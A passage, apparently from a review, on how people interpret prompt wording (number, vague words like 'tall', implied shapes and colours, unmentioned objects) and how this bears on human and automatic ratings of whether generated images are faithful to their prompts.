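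The same study tested 46 children who speak Slovenian, which has a singular, a plural and a separate dual form for two things. They accepted the singular for two objects 7.2% of the time and for four objects 4.3% of the time. Younger Slovenian children who were still learning the dual did not treat the singular as exact. Children seem to start taking "a button" to exclude two buttons once they know a specific form that the speaker could have used for two. The English plural is a weaker alternative to the singular because it doesn't specify a particular number.

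This is good evidence that hearers compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said. It also means the number of dogs a prompt permits may depend on the language. If Slovenian adults are like the older children, a Slovenian prompt for a dog rules out image B more firmly than English grammar alone does.

In French, *un* means both "a" and "one". Marchand and Barner asked 63 French-speaking children in Quebec whether there was *un* duck, cat or pig in a toy house. When there were two, children whose other questions included number words said yes 38% of the time, and those whose other questions included words like "some" said yes 49% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. French-speaking children accepted two animals for *un* less often than English-speaking children accepted two objects for "a".

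### Asking for one

To pass another test, the French-speaking children had to put exactly one biscuit on a plate at least two times out of three when the experimenter asked for *un* biscuit. All of them passed, but many then said that two ducks counted as *un* duck. English-speaking children show the same pattern. When Marušič and colleagues asked for "a button", the children in San Diego put exactly one on the plate 79% of the time.

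Marchand and Barner see no contradiction here. It would be odd to hand over two or three forks when someone asks for a fork, but much less odd to say yes when someone asks whether there is a fork in the bag. Like the child with the buttons, an image generator receives a request and has to produce something that satisfies it. If the comparison holds, image B is an odd response to the prompt even though there is a dog in the scene.

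However, a child who puts down one button may just prefer one, without thinking that two would be wrong. To find out, an experimenter has to offer people the wrong number and see whether they refuse it. Pearson and colleagues did this with adults, using cards that showed the Sesame Street character Big Bird. On each test trial, one card showed him with several kites (or several of some other object), one showed him with nothing, and one lay face down. The experimenter said, "Point to the card where Big Bird has a kite." Eight adults did three trials each, and on 23 of the 24 trials (96%) they chose the face-down card rather than one that showed too many objects.

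This is the most relevant result for image B. It involves adults, the word "a" and a fixed description, and the adults turned down a picture because it showed too many of the thing described. But eight people is a very small sample, and a pilot version had the opposite result. The pilot's warm-up cards had not shown that Big Bird could have the same type of object on more than one card, and every participant took the visible card, even when the number was wrong. Presumably they assumed the kites in front of them were the only ones in the game.

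The rejection rate therefore went from zero to nearly 100%, apparently depending on whether people thought a better picture might exist. This matters for collecting ratings, because a rater who would accept image B on its own may reject it after seeing from image A that a one-dog picture was available. Actual users are probably closer to the rater who has seen both images, since they can nearly always ask the generator for another picture.

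*Singular Interpretations Linger During the Processing of Plural Noun Phrases* (Patson, 2016) describes an earlier experiment which suggests that readers expect one object when they read a singular noun. Adults read a sentence such as "The parent handed the child the crayon", then saw a picture and said whether it showed an object mentioned in the sentence. They were told to ignore how many objects there were, but they still said yes faster to a picture of one crayon than to a picture of several. After "the crayons", the number in the picture made no difference. The experiment doesn't show that readers would rate a picture of two objects lower, since participants were only slower to say yes to several. The sentences also used "the", which may suggest a single object more strongly than "a" does.

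### "Dogs" when there is one dog

A prompt for "dogs" raises the opposite question of whether one dog is enough. "Emily fed giraffes" suggests that she fed more than one. If the plural literally meant "more than one", "Emily didn't feed giraffes" would be true when she fed exactly one, but most people understand it to mean that she fed none. Many linguists conclude that the plural literally means "one or more", and that hearers add "more than one" as an implicature.

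In *Plurality inferences are scalar implicatures*, Tieu, Bill and colleagues showed short stories to 43 adults and 28 children aged four and five. In one story, Emily visits a farm that has many pigs and feeds only one. A puppet then says that Emily fed pigs. In cases like this, the adults inferred "more than one" 92% of the time and the children 40%. As with "some", the children were much more willing than the adults to accept a sentence that is literally true but misleading.

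Pearson and colleagues found similar strictness when another eight adults heard "Point to the card where Big Bird has kites" and the visible options were one kite or nothing. They too chose the face-down card 96% of the time. The researchers then tested 32 new adults with the word "only" added. People still chose the face-down card 96% of the time for "only has a kite", but 35% of the time for "only has kites", so in most of those trials they accepted a single kite as "kites".

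To explain this, Pearson and colleagues suggest that people can drop an implicature more easily when it is part of what a sentence presupposes. "Big Bird only has kites" presupposes that he has kites and asserts that he has nothing else. They concede that there are other explanations. For example, the participants may have looked for something to contrast with "only kites", found nothing suitable among the visible cards, and assumed that the hidden card showed the contrasting picture. In any case, adding one word greatly changed which pictures people accepted for the plural and had no effect for "a", so results for bare phrases may not carry over to longer prompts.

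The difference between the two forms appears even in toddlers. Tieu (2019), in *A developmental asymmetry between the singular and plural*, reviews studies in which children of about two saw a picture of one object next to a picture of several. A plural noun made them look more at the picture of several objects, but in one of these studies a singular noun did not shift their gaze towards the single object. One explanation is that a child who hears a singular noun can find a suitable object in either picture, just as there is a dog in both A and B.

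### Objects that nobody mentioned

Image C adds a cat, which raises the question of whether mentioning one thing suggests that other things are absent. Half of the critical animations in the Mr Caveman study tested this. In one, a dog artist paints two of four available shapes, the triangle and the heart. When asked what the dog painted, Mr Caveman says it painted the triangle. The children objected to such answers 31% of the time, and the adults always did.

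The adults objected less strongly here than they did with "some", though. A third of their objections were indirect, such as "yes, but he also painted the heart". They flatly rejected 67% of the underinformative sentences that left out an object, compared with 88% of those with "some". They seem to have found an unmentioned object more forgivable than the wrong quantity word.

Katsos and Bishop then reversed the procedure and had people choose a picture to match a sentence. They showed 10 adults and 15 five-year-olds four pictures, in which the dog had painted only the triangle, only the heart, the triangle and the heart, or the triangle and the star. Mr Caveman said that in his story the dog painted the triangle. On items like this, the children chose the correct picture about 91% of the time and the one with the extra heart about 4% of the time. They also did well with "some", choosing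 correctly 83% of the time. The adults made one error in the entire experiment.

These choices fit the exhaustive reading, but the materials made that reading easy. As in Levinson's world of blocks, there were only a few shapes to consider, all of them on the screen, so the result may not carry over to a photograph of a cat.

Choosing the triangle alone also doesn't imply that the other picture is wrong. The indirect objections may be more informative about image C, since many people would probably say "yes, but there's also a cat" about it.

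### Adding a middle option

People can't give a qualified yes when they can answer only yes or no. Katsos and Bishop added a middle option by showing the same animations to 18 new children and 10 adults and having them reward Mr Caveman's answers with a small, big or huge strawberry. The adults always gave the huge strawberry to fully informative answers, the big one to underinformative answers and the small one to false answers. Of the 18 children, 16 consistently gave the big strawberry to underinformative answers, and the other two mostly gave the small one.

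In the yes/no version, most children had said that the same answers were right. Katsos and Bishop conclude that the children noticed the fault but did not think it serious enough to call the answer wrong, which they call pragmatic tolerance. The two versions used different children, so the study doesn't show that any one child's response changed. But the groups were similar in age and saw the same materials, and the difference between 71% acceptance and almost no top marks is hard to explain otherwise.

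Adults rate plurals in much the same way. Tieu, Romoli and Crain (2020), in *Testing theories of plural meanings*, found that adults distinguish between two sentences that both fit badly when there is only one object. According to Linglib's online summary of the study, *Tieu, Bill, Romoli & Crain (2020)*, when Koala had bought one pear, adults gave the middle-sized strawberry to "Koala bought pears" and the smallest to "Koala didn't buy pears", which is literally false.

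If people see image B in the same way, as true to the prompt but slightly off, their ratings will depend heavily on the format. A yes/no task has no middle answer, so some raters will say yes because there is a dog, and others will say no because there are two. They will seem to disagree about the image, when they may only disagree about how bad a fault has to be before they say no. Small changes to the instructions could easily change the majority answer.

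The same raters should agree more on a graded scale. On the scale from 1 to 5 that Wiles and colleagues used, I expect B to score about 3 or 4, and a photograph of an empty lawn to score 1. A middle score would then reflect a judgment that the image is partly right, and a developer who converts the scores into "faithful" and "unfaithful" would lose that judgment.

In a side-by-side comparison, nearly everyone should choose A over B. Pearson and colleagues found in pilot work that participants always picked a card with the right number of objects when one was visible. If 95 of 100 voters choose A, a reward model fitted to their votes will score A about 3 points higher than B. The gap would be the same if the voters thought B was terrible. To reflect that B has only a minor fault, the model must also be trained on comparisons between B and worse images, such as the empty lawn.

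These predictions may not carry over to image generators. The strawberries were a reward for Mr Caveman's English, and his fault was saying too little about a scene that everyone could see. A generator that returns image B has instead added something to the scene. Raters might judge an extra dog more harshly than a missing word, because the user did not ask for it. They might also be more lenient, because the image does contain a dog. The card and picture-choice experiments avoid this problem by starting from the words, but their participants chose between pictures and did not score them. None of these experiments asked adults to score a single picture against a fixed phrase on a graded scale.

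## Experiments on vague words and unstated details

Anyone can count two dogs in image B, though people may disagree about whether two dogs satisfy the prompt. With "tall", "red" or "beside", people can disagree about whether the word applies even when they see the same picture clearly and know the word well. Hampton (2007) notes in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that there is arguably no precise height at which a man becomes tall.

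### "Tall" compared with what?

A size word needs a comparison class, the group of things the speaker judges the size against. A tall toddler, for example, is shorter than a short adult. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, tested how four-year-olds choose the class. The children saw nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", between 1 and 9 inches high, and picked out the tall ones and the short ones. Their choices shifted when the array included four extra pimwits that were taller or shorter than the rest. Extra objects with a different look and a different name had no such effect, but different-looking objects did affect the choices if they were also called "pimwits".

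The noun helps to select the comparison class. "A tall man beside a car" should mean a man who is tall for a man, whatever the height of the car. But sometimes the noun leaves a choice of class. *Warm (for Winter)* tested 837 people on 15 pairs of adjectives and found that listeners favour the class that would make the remark worth making. "It's warm" on a January day usually means warm for winter, whereas "it's cold" can mean cold for the year as a whole.

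Even when the class is clear, people disagree about borderline cases. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 people a picture of five men of different heights and asked whether sentences about them were true or false. About 46% said "tall" was true of a man of 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm) and 45% said it was false, but only 25% said "not tall" was true of him. Many people apparently wanted to withhold both descriptions. When images are scored with questions, the shares of "yes" answers to "Is the man tall?" and "Is the man not tall?" can therefore total less than 100%.

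*Semantic Adaptation to the Interpretation of Gradable Adjectives via Active Linguistic Interaction* describes earlier work suggesting that people partly judge words like "tall" and "heavy" against their own bodies, so a tall rater may be harder to satisfy. One person's judgments can also vary. Paul Égré models such judgments by assuming that people perceive a height with some random error and compare it with a personal criterion, which they raise when the question is whether someone is "clearly tall".

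### Colours and positions

Almost everyone accepts the central shades of a colour word, but fewer people accept the borderline ones. Buchner, Richter and Lenhard (2026), in *The Processing of Color Words in Sentence Comprehension*, tested the central shades in three experiments with 222 German speakers. In the first, 80 people read sentences that gave one of four colours to an object that can be any colour, such as a ball or an umbrella. After each sentence, they saw a picture and decided whether the sentence had mentioned the object in it. They answered faster when the object's colour in the picture matched the colour word.

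The pictures used pure yellow, red, blue and green, so the experiment doesn't show where red gives way to orange. Earlier experiments that Buchner and colleagues review suggest that the exact shade may matter. In those experiments, the sentences only implied a colour, and the advantage for a matching picture disappeared when the picture's colours were less saturated. A washed-out red may be a poor example of red even if people would still call it red.

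In 1996, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler studied spatial words by showing people pictures with an O at the centre and an X in one of 48 positions around it. People rated from 1 to 9 how well a sentence such as "The X is above the O" described each picture. Ratings for "above" were highest when the X was directly over the O, intermediate when it was higher but off to one side, and low when it was level with the O or below it. Ratings for "next to" fell as the letters got farther apart. If a generator puts a lamp above a table but well to the left, the image is therefore a mediocre example of "above" rather than an error in the relation.

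### Scoring "a tall man beside a car"

Suppose an image for this prompt shows a man standing two metres from the door. Judging by the car, he is about 183 cm tall. According to *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, philosophers and psychologists generally attribute vagueness to people using different cut-offs for the same word. Assume, for illustration, that cut-offs for "tall man" follow a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 183 cm then exceeds the cut-offs of about 73% of people, so "tall" scores 0.73. A man of 175 cm would score 0.16, and one of 190 cm would score 0.98.

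If 80% of people would accept two metres as "beside", and everyone agrees that there is a man and a car, the score for the whole prompt depends on how people's judgments of "tall" and "beside" are related. If people who are strict about "tall" are no stricter than others about "beside", about 58% (0.73 × 0.80) will accept both. The figure could be as high as 73% if the same people are strict about both words, or as low as 53% if different people are strict about each. Multiplying the scores for single words therefore gives only a guess at the score for the whole prompt.

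A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of a rater's personal cut-off the image falls on. A rater whose cut-off is 180 cm says yes to both the man of 183 cm and the man of 190 cm, so the answers don't show that the second is a better example. A "no" also doesn't show whether the man was too short or too far from the car.

With enough raters, the share who say yes recovers much of the lost detail, because their cut-offs differ. This works only if the developer keeps the share, since a majority vote turns both 0.58 and 0.98 into a plain yes. Developers often use three raters per image to save money, but three raters can produce only four different shares. The share also measures agreement between people, which is not quite the same as how well the image fits the prompt. If everyone had a cut-off of 180 cm, the man of 183 cm would score 1 even though everyone regarded him as only just tall.

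### Shapes that a sentence implies

Unlike vague words, most details of most images, such as the dog's four legs, don't appear in the prompt at all. The best-known experiment on such details is in *Language Comprehenders Mentally Represent the Shapes of Objects* (Zwaan, Stanfield and Yaxley, 2002). Participants read a sentence that put an eagle either in the sky or in its nest, then saw a drawing of an eagle with its wings either spread or folded. They had to say whether the eagle had appeared in the sentence. The right answer was yes for both drawings, but people gave it about 64 milliseconds sooner when the wings suited the location. In a second experiment, participants only had to name the object, and they were again faster when its shape matched the sentence.

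Zwaan and Pecher (2012), in *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, repeated the yes/no version twice online with the same sentences and pictures. Rommers, Meyer and Huettig (2013), in *Object Shape and Orientation Do Not Routinely Influence Performance During Language Processing*, used Dutch speakers and varied the task. The results for shape were as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Time saved when the shape matched |
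|---|---|---|
| Zwaan, Stanfield and Yaxley, yes/no | 42 | 64 ms |
| Zwaan and Pecher, yes/no, first repeat | 176 | 57 ms |
| Zwaan and Pecher, yes/no, second repeat | 176 | 70 ms |
| Rommers and colleagues, yes/no | 44 | 50 ms |
| Rommers and colleagues, naming | 52 | 16 ms (not significant in the main analysis) |
| Rommers and colleagues, naming after forming a mental image | 88 | 20 ms |

The effect on yes/no answers is solid, but results for other details are less consistent. Early experiments found a similar advantage when the picture matched the implied orientation, such as an upright nail after a sentence about hammering it into the floor. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) found no compelling evidence of this advantage in nearly 4,000 people. For implied colour, two early studies found that people were slower when the picture matched, by roughly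 140 to 150 milliseconds. Zwaan and Pecher repeated the colour experiment twice and found that people were faster with a matching picture, by 157 milliseconds in one attempt and 85 in the other.

### What the shape effect shows

Researchers originally thought that readers simulate the scene, reactivating some of the visual processes they would use to see it. Ostarek, Joosen and colleagues (2019), in *Are visual processes causally involved in "perceptual simulation" effects*, tried to disrupt those processes. Their participants listened to the sentences while watching either a blank screen or rapidly changing coloured rectangles, which interfere with basic vision. The shape effect persisted with the rectangles, and also with patterns made from distorted photographs. But when the screen flashed pictures of recognisable objects, the effect fell from 31 milliseconds to 5. Such pictures bring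 the objects' meanings to mind, so Ostarek and colleagues concluded that the effect depends mostly on knowledge of meaning and is unlikely to depend on visual simulation.

Speed, Mak and McRae (2026) tested people who don't consciously experience visual imagery in *Investigating mental simulation during sentence comprehension in aphantasia*. After reading about a dog that was hard to find in the mud, these participants too responded better to a picture in the colour the sentence implied. Speed and colleagues take this as evidence of unconscious simulation, but by Ostarek and colleagues' reasoning it could equally reflect knowledge about mud.

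For judging images, the more important question is whether readers infer the folded wings at all when they are just reading. Whether they store them as something like a picture or something like a fact matters little. The weak effect in the naming task suggests that readers often don't make this inference, or that it is too faint to affect what they do next. People may also adopt a strategy when they know a picture is coming. *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* describes how this could happen in colour experiments, where a matching colour normally appears only when the right answer is yes and so gives the answer away. In *Language comprehenders retain implied shape and orientation of objects* (2009), people read the whole list of sentences before seeing any pictures and still recognised matching pictures better, which is evidence that strategy doesn't explain everything.

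This dispute is less of a problem for image ratings than for theories of reading, because raters always compare words with a picture, and the shape effect is most reliable in such comparisons.

Rommers and colleagues also ran a rating experiment, which is closer to a test of faithfulness than their reaction-time measures. Forty people saw each sentence above a picture and rated the fit from 1 to 10. Pictures with the implied shape scored 3.3 points higher than pictures with the wrong shape. In the yes/no task, other participants from the same pool made errors on only 3.5% of the trials with these materials, so they nearly always agreed that the wrongly shaped object had appeared in the sentence. A mismatch in an unstated detail can therefore lower a picture's rating by about a third of the scale, even when it hardly changes yes/no answers.

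The ratings for orientation differed even more, by 4.6 points, although orientation had no reliable effect on reaction times in the same study. So reaction times are a poor guide to how much people will mark a picture down. However, these raters had instructions to judge shape or orientation specifically. An ordinary rater without such instructions may not notice that the eagle in the nest has its wings spread, and would then mark the picture down less.

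### Why nobody mentions that the banana is yellow

Readers have good reason to fill in the usual details, because speakers tend to leave them out. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, measured this tendency with pictures of six different objects. Speakers described one object so that a listener could find it. A name such as "the tomato" was always enough to identify the object, so speakers didn't need to mention its colour.

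Before the first experiment, 40 other people used a slider to rate how typical each colour was of each object. A red tomato scored 97 out of 100, a yellow apple 58 and a blue pepper 2. Speakers named the colour more often when the score was lower, with a correlation of −0.86. In the second experiment, 31 speakers named the colour of 75.3% of unusually coloured objects and 14.3% of normally coloured ones, and no speaker showed the opposite tendency.

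*How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* cites earlier findings that people tend to name an object's colour if that kind of object comes in many colours, such as a blue cup, even when the listener doesn't need it, but not if the object has its usual colour, such as a yellow banana.

These figures can be used to calculate how much a listener can infer when a speaker doesn't mention a colour. Speakers in the second experiment left out the colour for 85.7% of normally coloured objects and 24.7% of unusually coloured ones, so they were about 3.5 times as likely to omit it when it was normal. Suppose a listener already believes that 90% of tomatoes are red, which is odds of 9 to 1. On hearing "a tomato" without a colour, the listener should multiply those odds by 3.5, which gives about 31 to 1, or 97%. The Rational Speech Acts model uses the same reasoning, but it assumes how speakers behave,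 while this calculation uses their measured behaviour. The factor of 3.5 is only a rough guide, because half the objects in the experiment had odd colours, and speakers may behave differently when odd colours are rare.

A prompt is usually a request rather than a report, but that probably doesn't matter much here. A user who wants a blue tomato has an obvious reason to say so. A user who doesn't mention colour either expects red or doesn't mind, so a red tomato is fine in both cases. This argument doesn't help with umbrellas, which have no usual colour. The usual colour can also depend on the setting, since a steak is normally red in a butcher's window and brown on a plate.

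The omission of a whole object from a caption is harder to interpret. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared the captions of a large collection of photographs with separate labels for the objects in them. Of 73 kinds of object, the most often omitted was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, the omitted objects were mostly small or medium-sized. People leave out a bicycle in the background because it is unimportant, not because it is obvious. So a caption that mentions only a dog is fairly weak evidence that the photograph contains nothing else, and image C would be less surprising if the cat were small and in the distance.

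Misra and colleagues built this into an image classifier by separating two questions, whether something is visible and whether it is worth mentioning. If v is the probability that the thing is in the picture, the probability that a person mentions it is

h = v × r₁ + (1 − v) × r₀,

where r₁ is the chance of a mention when the thing is there and r₀ the chance when it isn't. For the colour of a banana, v might be 0.99 and r₁ only 0.1. With r₀ close to zero, h is then about 0.1, even though the yellow is almost certainly there. Both probabilities depend on the image. The trained model learned to mention a fence between a bear and a person more readily than a fence at a football match, and to leave out the colour of a pumpkin.

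### False, odd or merely unexpected

People can respond to an atypical image in three ways. A picture of a blue banana makes the prompt "a yellow banana" false. The same picture fits the prompt "a banana", but it is odd because it conflicts with what those words would normally convey. A green banana is unexpected, but most people accept it because they know that bananas start out green.

Reaction times can't show whether a picture contradicts the sentence or only fails to suit a detail the sentence implies. People slowed down when a picture contradicted a colour word, as in the study by Buchner and colleagues, and also when the eagle's wings didn't suit the nest. In both cases the correct answer was "yes", because the question was only whether the sentence had mentioned the object. "Yes" was therefore correct for a picture of a green umbrella after a sentence about a blue one, although that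 picture would not be faithful to the prompt "a blue umbrella".

People's descriptions show which details are unusual, but not when an unusual detail becomes unacceptable. Speakers named colours more often the less typical the colours were, but a speaker who says "the green tomato" may have no objection to green tomatoes. The ratings that Rommers and colleagues collected show that a mismatch lowers the score, but not why. A 5 out of 10 could come from someone who finds the picture odd or from someone who finds it a little surprising.

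Asking people whether a sentence is true separates false descriptions from the other two cases, at least when the description is not borderline. The strawberry experiment with Mr Caveman also let people mark a description as true but poor, by choosing the middle reward. None of the experiments on colour or shape described here offered a comparable choice.

In a test that did so, people could judge whether the description is true of each picture and whether someone who had asked for that description should accept it. They would answer no to both questions for a false image, yes and then no for an odd one, and yes to both for an unexpected but acceptable one. For image D, they would presumably agree that the description is true but disagree about whether the picture should be accepted.

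## What people mark down when they rate generated images

People who rate generated images also have to decide whether a picture is acceptable for its prompt. Their ratings cover thousands of images with the faults that generators produce, whereas the language experiments used small sets of simple pictures. But ratings depend on what raters are asked. Raters whose instructions mention missing details will look for them, and an extra cat won't affect the rating if the form has no place to record it.

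### Stated and unstated expectations

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) asked people in ten countries to rate images of their own culture. One prompt, "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but someone familiar with these weddings would expect to see both.

The researchers took descriptions of customs from Cultural Atlas, an educational resource, and had a language model turn them into short prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates. Three people from the relevant country checked each prompt, and the researchers kept the 983 that a majority approved. Four generators produced 3,637 images, slightly fewer than four per prompt because safety filters blocked some. Three raters from the relevant country judged each image.

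Raters scored the match between image and prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1, and their instructions told them to check both the elements stated in the prompt and those left unstated. For "People offering flowers to Saraswati statue", the stated elements are the people, the flowers, the act of offering and the statue. The unstated ones include a suitable setting, such as a temple, appropriate clothes, and the goddess's usual features, such as her stringed instrument. A score of 0.5 meant something was wrong or missing but not central to the scene. Raters who gave less than 1 had to say which kind of element was at fault and explain why.

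Of all the ratings, 44% were below 1. Raters gave these reasons:

| Elements at fault | Share of scores below 1 |
|---|---|
| Stated only | 50.3% |
| Unstated only | 31.2% |
| Both | 17.9% |

Nayak and colleagues report that 68% of the failures involved elements stated in the prompt and 49% involved unstated ones. These figures add up to more than 100% because 17.9% of failures involved both. Of all ratings, about 30% reported a fault in a stated element, 22% reported a fault in an unstated element, and 14% reported faults only in unstated elements.

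The 14% is the most useful figure for comparing the literal and pragmatic accounts. These raters found nothing wrong with how the images depicted what the prompt said, so the images should have passed on the literal account, but the raters still withheld the full score. However, their instructions told them to look for unstated elements, so the ratings show that people can find such faults when asked and that generated images often have them, but not how many people would have objected without the instructions.

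Stated and unstated elements are also hard to tell apart. Raters had to highlight the words that the image didn't match, and they often chose words like "Iranian" or "Brazilian", sometimes because the image lacked something specific to the country. If a family doesn't look Brazilian, a rater could call this a fault in a stated element, because the prompt contains the word, or in an unstated one, because the prompt doesn't describe what a Brazilian family looks like.

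About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated elements, compared with about one-third of those from Japan and Iran. Nayak and colleagues conclude that generators miss unstated expectations more often in Asia and the Middle East. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how raters in each country distinguished stated from unstated elements.

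They also found that a separate overall score correlated more strongly with the match score (0.68) than with image quality (0.45) and concluded that raters put faithfulness ahead of looks. This is weak evidence because the question for the overall score, how well the image reflects the prompt, is nearly the same as the question for the match score.

### What disagreement between raters means

Raters agreed little on the match score, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could mean that some raters were careless, the instructions were unclear, or people expect different things. The written comments help distinguish these explanations.

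Sometimes two raters noticed the same fault but gave different scores. One prompt described a Polish family passing round a platter of pierogi. Two raters complained that the food in the image was not pierogi, but one scored the image 0 and the other 0.5. They agreed about what the prompt required and differed only on how serious the fault was. Similarly, people in the strawberry experiment could recognise a poor description without calling it wrong.

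Less often, raters found different faults in the same image. For a prompt about Sikh children in an Indian classroom, one rater thought the children looked foreign and another objected that Sikh girls don't wear turbans. Averaging their scores would hide that each had noticed a fault the other hadn't mentioned.

Older raters gave somewhat lower scores. Those aged 45 and over gave an average of 0.68, compared with 0.75 from those aged 18 to 24, while randomly chosen groups differed by only about 0.01. The age gap was much larger in Chile, where the older group averaged 0.45 and the younger group 0.77. Men and women differed by only 0.02 overall, but women gave higher scores than men in Chile and lower scores in China. Chile had only 35 raters and China 40, so a few strict raters could have produced the gaps within those countries.

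Raters may therefore share expectations about unstated details even when alpha is low. But a low alpha does mean that one person's score is a poor guide to another's, and a developer who keeps only the scores will lose the comments that explain them.

### Automatic scores compared with the raters

Nayak and colleagues compared the ratings with several automatic metrics. UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on human preferences and scores, agreed best with the raters on how well images matched their prompts, with a correlation of 0.31. VIEScore, which uses a vision-language model to score the image and explain the score, reached 0.30. TIFA, which uses questions about the things a prompt mentions, did worse, possibly because it doesn't test anything the prompt leaves unstated.

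The best metrics come close to the correlation between human raters, which was only 0.38, but a metric could score higher than that. Suppose each rater's score is a judgment that all raters share plus some independent noise. A metric that captured the shared judgment perfectly would correlate at about √0.38, or 0.62, with a single rater. On this assumption, the metrics still miss a lot of the shared judgment.

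VIEScore's explanations also differed from the raters'. Four language models graded how well its explanations covered the raters' complaints, and the average grade was 2.19 out of 5. In one example, a Japanese family celebrates New Year with osechi-ryori, the traditional holiday dishes. A rater said the food looked more like sushi, but VIEScore's explanation was that osechi-ryori featured prominently.

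Giving VIEScore the raters' instructions raised its correlation with their ratings only from 0.30 to 0.32, and the grade for its explanations only from 2.19 to 2.37. Telling a model to check for unstated details presumably doesn't help much if it can't recognise them.

### Invented and exaggerated details

The unstated faults in that study were usually things that were missing or wrong. Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, also looked at things that generators add. They studied images of social activities such as dances, meals and games, and asked raters from 11 countries three questions about each image:

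- How well does it show the activity in your country?
- How exaggerated is it?
- How incorrect is it?

Two people rated each image on five-point scales. The questions were closer to asking whether the picture was true to life, and none asked whether it matched its prompt, although the prompts named both the activity and the country.

One of the activities is "elephant ant man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Some generated images showed actual elephants. CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between an image and a text, scored an image with elephants higher than a more accurate one.

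To catch such errors, Malakouti and colleagues had language models list the details one would expect to see, such as clothes, objects and how people are arranged. A vision-language model then described the generated image. Their score has three parts. Alignment (A) is the share of expected details that appear in the description. Hallucination (H) is the share of described details that match nothing on the list. Exaggeration (E) measures how much more strongly the image matches stereotypes of the country than real photographs do. The final score is

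[A + (1 − H) + (1 − E)] / 3.

Penalising the additions brought the score closer to human judgments of how well the image showed the activity:

| Model that described the image | Alignment only | With hallucination | With exaggeration too |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The figures are correlations with the raters' scores, and two raters' scores correlated at 0.58. The improvement is modest, and with Qwen2.5-VL the hallucination penalty alone made no difference. The method did far better than asking the same two models the raters' question directly, which gave correlations of 0.20 and 0.10. A stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 0.48 when asked directly, so the detailed scoring mainly helps weaker models.

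The hallucination penalty is an absence check, meaning it tests that the image leaves out something the prompt did not ask for. It is less strict than the exhaustive reading because it allows unmentioned things that are on the list. For the monkey cutting a cake, the list would presumably include a knife but not a cat, so the penalty is one practical way to accept the knife and reject the cat. But it would also penalise a parked bicycle behind a group of dancers, which most people would probably ignore.

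The ratings don't show that people object to harmless extras like the bicycle. Raters judged how incorrect the image was, and an object the prompt doesn't mention isn't necessarily incorrect. Their answers about incorrectness and faithfulness correlated at −0.73, but the same people answered both questions about the same image, so their general impression of it may have influenced both.

### When the prompt mentions something that should not appear

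An image of "elephant ant man" shouldn't contain actual elephants, even though the prompt contains the word. Figurative language causes the same problem more widely. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (September 2026) give the example "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up". The prompt mentions a dragon only to describe the island, but a generator may draw a dragon anyway. They call this figurative vehicle intrusion, since "vehicle" is the linguistic term for the thing something is compared to.

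One study tested five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, on 193 prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. The vision-language model GPT-5.5 scored every image from 0 to 3 on four multiple-choice questions: whether the real subject was visible, whether the vehicle (the thing the subject is figuratively compared to) stayed out of the scene, whether the scene was coherent, and whether the figurative meaning came across. Only 33.6% of the images got top marks for keeping the vehicle out, and 57.9% scored 0 or 1. Over 70% got top marks on each of the other three questions.

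These scores come from a model, so Ma and colleagues also had 12 people answer the same questions about 30 images. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's. Individual raters also agreed well, at 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably partly because the form already specified what should be absent, so raters only had to check whether there was a dragon, not decide whether "dragon" was figurative. Their answers don't show how much an ordinary user would mind seeing one.

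The study also used presence checks, which test whether something the prompt asks for is in the image. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions from the prompts without being told which words were figurative. On these questions, 168 of 200 images got a perfect score, and the scores had essentially no correlation (−0.04) with those that took figurative meaning into account. GPT-Image-2 ranked first of the five generators on the presence checks but fourth when figurative meaning was taken into account.

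An image of a dragon-shaped island with a dragon sitting on it could pass on the literal account, because the dragon doesn't contradict the prompt. It fails on the pragmatic account, because someone who wanted a real dragon there would have said so. Checking that a dragon is present is worse than either account, since it would fail an image that correctly shows only the island.

### The same images in four rating formats

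Different studies use different images, so it is hard to tell how much the rating format matters. To compare formats, Wiles and colleagues collected ratings of the same images with their scale, word marking, yes/no questions and side-by-side choices. They began in 2024 with four generators that are now obsolete, so the rankings are only of historical interest, but how they changed between formats is still informative.

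On about 1,000 prompts drawn from existing datasets, the generator Muse did better than Imagen in the word-by-word format, but Imagen did better in the side-by-side choice. The scale and the yes/no questions showed no significant difference between the two. A third generator, SDXL, also beat Imagen in the word-by-word format and lost to it side by side, so a developer could have reached opposite conclusions by choosing a different format.

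The study doesn't establish why this happened. Raters who compared whole images may have responded to extra objects, which word marking can't record, or to how attractive the images were.

The formats conflicted less when Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters agreed well. The harder prompts included one that names the soft drink Irn-Bru, which some raters may not know, and one for "a futuristic sculpture", which people can imagine in many ways. Leaving out such prompts makes the rankings of generators more stable, but it also removes many cases where people differ about what the words convey, so the remaining results may make faithfulness look more clear-cut than it is.

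Faulty yes/no questions can also lower the score of an accurate image. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", raters who used the scale or marked words gave four images full or nearly full scores. The same images scored between 0.5 and 0.67 in the yes/no format. The software that wrote the questions had asked whether there were cars, so the correct answer, "no", lowered the score.

### Counting objects without seeing the prompt

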